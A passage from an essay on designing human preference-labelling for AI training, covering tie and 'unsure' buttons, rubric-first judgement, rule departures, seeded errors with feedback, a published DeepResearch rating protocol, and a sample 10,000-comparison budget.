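where θ is at least 1 and measures how readily raters declare a tie. The chance of a tie is whatever remains after adding the chances that A wins and that B wins. If θ is 3 and the reward gap is 1.10, raters prefer A 50% of the time, prefer B 10% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time.

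Suppose the form forbids ties, and raters who would have declared one toss a coin instead, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes. A gets 70% of the labels, and fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.85, which is too small. If raters can declare ties but the developer discards them, A gets 50 of every 60 remaining labels and the estimated gap is 1.61, which is too large. The tie option therefore helps only if the developer uses the ties in training.

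Raters should have an "unsure" button separate from the one for ties. A rater who knows the subject and finds two answers equally good has provided information about them, but when a rater can't follow either answer, the company should send the comparison to someone else. Both buttons also give raters an easy way to avoid work, so the company should check whether a few people account for most of the ties.

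### Criteria first, overall verdict last

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose a compromise between a rubric and an overall judgement. People first score each aspect of a case as independently as possible, and only then form an overall judgement, which doesn't have to be the sum of the scores. Scoring first makes it harder for a first impression to influence the rest of the assessment, and the overall judgement can include things that no criterion covers.

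The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers scored recruits on six traits, then closed their eyes and imagined the recruit as a soldier before giving an overall score. By Kahneman's account, the overall score predicted performance about as well as the six trait scores combined, and both predicted it much better than the army's old interviews.

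In Wilson and Schooler's experiment with college courses, by contrast, rating every attribute first made students' choices match expert opinion less well. Interviewers may know better which traits matter in a soldier than students know which attributes matter in a course. Raters could resemble either group, depending on the task and on who wrote the criteria. Scoring a rubric also took the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* more than twice as long per assessment as choosing between two outputs.

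Raters must judge each criterion themselves. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared raters with and without AI help on the same items. In one item, raters chose between two replies to a worried user. All three unassisted raters chose the reply that matched the existing label, though none was more than 50% confident. The assisted raters saw a list of sub-questions, such as which reply was more empathetic, with the AI's answers already filled in. All of these answers favored the same reply with 100% confidence. Each one restated the AI's overall preference, though the list looked like careful analysis. The item isn't typical, because it was among those where AI help affected raters most.

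### Departures from a rule

If the guidelines require raters to prefer a reply with a citation, a rater who finds that the citation is fake needs a way to report it. The form could have fields for the verdict the rule requires, the rater's own verdict, and a one-sentence reason if they differ. Someone could then read the reasons and revise the rule if the same reason keeps coming up.

A project at the language-learning company Duolingo, described in *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), used part of this procedure. Raters labelled short sentences by who might say them, such as an adult or a vegetarian. The raters judged each sentence before anyone considered an AI model's answer, and flagged borderline cases for the team to discuss. Recurring problems led to clearer guidelines, for instance on whether "I was vegetarian 10 years ago" counts. A senior expert reviewed some disputed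 labels but kept the rater's original answer unless there was clear evidence against it.

The project had no comparison group, so it can't show that the labels became more accurate. Its raters also flagged unclear cases, which is a smaller step than overruling a clear rule. But it does show that a revision can make old and new labels hard to compare. For speakers' gender, the kappa between old and new labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. A developer who mixed the old and new English labels would be combining two almost unrelated measurements.

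If raters must give a reason only when they depart from the rule, following it becomes the quickest way to finish the form. The company could also ask for reasons on a random share of verdicts that follow the rule. It should ask for something checkable, such as the sentence that the cited page contradicts, because people can write plausible reasons for choices they never made.

### Seeded errors with feedback

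Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The machine then displays a message that the weapon was artificial, whether or not the screener spotted it. Screeners therefore see targets more often and get feedback that the job otherwise lacks. A company could likewise show raters each seeded error after they judge the reply.

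The evidence from visual search is encouraging but narrow. In Becker and colleagues' work, planted targets mostly helped people find similar targets, so a company would have to plant many kinds of fault. It should also give feedback only on the planted faults, given what Caruso and colleagues found about feedback after every trial.

Encountering errors doesn't seem to be enough to make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Whether the first three tables contained AI errors made no difference to how people checked the next seven. Their attitudes to AI mattered more. Those with a less favourable view of it corrected its answers more often and were more accurate overall, although some of their corrections were wrong. A company might therefore benefit from recruiting a few sceptics.

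### Rotation and breaks

Breaks are meant to prevent fatigue, and rotation can also limit how long a rater spends on distressing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* predicts that the longer raters work on such material, the more they will prefer comforting replies that validate everything the user says. If this untested prediction is right, moving raters to other work every few days would keep the effect small. But raters who keep changing projects have to learn new guidelines each time, which could cause other mistakes.

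### One published protocol

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, published the full guidelines for a preference study that used several of these procedures. Sixteen raters, all with at least a master's degree, compared long AI-written research reports on more than 5,000 questions. They had to work in this order:

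1. Note what the question asks for.
2. Read both reports in full without comparing them.
3. Reread them side by side on four criteria, which were alignment with the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence.
4. Choose a report and write one to three sentences on the main reason.

Lv and colleagues set no weights on the criteria in their guidelines because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. But they also gave raters a priority order to use as a tie-breaker when the criteria conflicted, with alignment first and coherence last. Weights matter only when criteria conflict, so a rater who followed this order strictly would reveal little about their own trade-offs, though they would still have to judge which report did better on each criterion.

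Raters couldn't declare a tie. In pilot studies, they had often declared ties on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. Instead, at least three raters judged each pair, and the majority vote set the label. A 2–1 vote gives the same label as a 3–0 vote, so a developer who wants to know how close a pair was has to keep the vote counts. Raters could also report low confidence or mark a pair as outside their expertise.

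The protocol capped work at 30 pairs a day, with a break after at most four hours. At the recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, 30 pairs take 5 to 7.5 hours. Because the reports were long, collecting three judgements on each of 5,000 pairs would be expensive, taking 2,500 to 3,750 hours.

To join the project, raters had to match at least 80% of the gold labels on 20 practice pairs and then discuss the results with the lead rater. The researchers had agreed on those labels after "extensive discussion", so some of the pairs were probably close. Raters in OpenAI's early studies agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A rater who matched the gold labels at that rate would have about a 34% chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 right, while one who matched 90% of them would have about a 96% chance.

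A pass mark on the practice round may exclude people for the independent judgement the project wants. Lv and colleagues explain that the round was meant to align raters' understanding of the criteria without imposing one taste. But researchers can't tell from a score of 14 out of 20 whether a candidate misunderstood "usefulness" or just cared about it more than they did. A company could ease the problem by basing the pass mark on pairs with a clear factual answer and using close pairs only in the discussion, where a candidate can defend an unusual choice.

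The gold pairs, which made up 5% of later work, came from the same 20 practice pairs, so raters had already seen and perhaps discussed them. A good score on them could mean only that raters remembered the answers. The study also didn't compare its protocol with a simpler one, so nobody knows how much each step contributed.

### A design for 10,000 comparisons

Suppose a company wants 20 raters to label 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and has an AI that can suggest the better reply in each pair. These numbers are an example to show how the procedures fit together, not a standard.

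On 8,000 comparisons, the rater records a verdict, sees the suggestion and then gives a final verdict. No suggestion appears on the other 2,000, which are chosen at random. The rater knows at the start whether a suggestion will appear. The form has buttons for "tie" and "unsure", a box for factual errors, and a space to explain any departure from the guidelines.

| Part of the design | Share of the 10,000 | Extra judgements |
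|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 20% | 0 |
| Second rater | 20% | 2,000 |
| Repeat items | 5% | 500 |
| Altered copies with seeded errors | 3% | 300 |
| Total | | 2,800 |

The company therefore pays for 12,800 judgements, 28% more than the minimum. At five minutes each, the extra judgements take about 233 hours. The second raters all see suggestions after their first verdict, and their comparisons are split evenly between the assisted and unassisted groups. The repeats come only from unassisted comparisons, because a rater might remember a suggestion.

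| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Two assisted raters' final verdicts agree about 71% of the time, but an assisted and an unassisted rater's only about 61% | Train on first verdicts, and replace the suggested winner with flags for possible faults |
| Both of these figures are clearly higher than agreement between first verdicts | Keep the suggestion and train on final verdicts |
| First verdicts are much faster when a suggestion will follow | Withhold the suggestion on more comparisons |
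| A rater repeats fewer than 16 of 25 earlier choices | Have an expert review more of that rater's work |
| Raters catch 80% of seeded errors in the first half of the project and 60% in the second | Shorten shifts or relax time limits, and rate a sample from the second half again |
| Three raters give the same reason for departing from a rule | Revise the rule and rate the affected pairs again |

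The first row uses figures from the earlier example, where raters copy half the time. With 1,000 comparisons in each group, the gap between the two agreement rates has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The seeded errors provide 150 results in each half of the project, just enough to detect the fall shown in the table.

Each rater gets 25 repeated comparisons, which is too few to justify a harsh penalty. A rater who guesses would match fewer than 16 of their earlier choices about 89% of the time, while one who normally repeats 80% of their choices would do so only about 2% of the time. But if careful raters repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the small retest, about a quarter of them would also match fewer than 16.

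A company with less money could drop the second raters, which would cut the extra judgements from 2,800 to 800. It could still see how often raters switch to the suggested reply, but it would have much less evidence on whether switching improves their verdicts.
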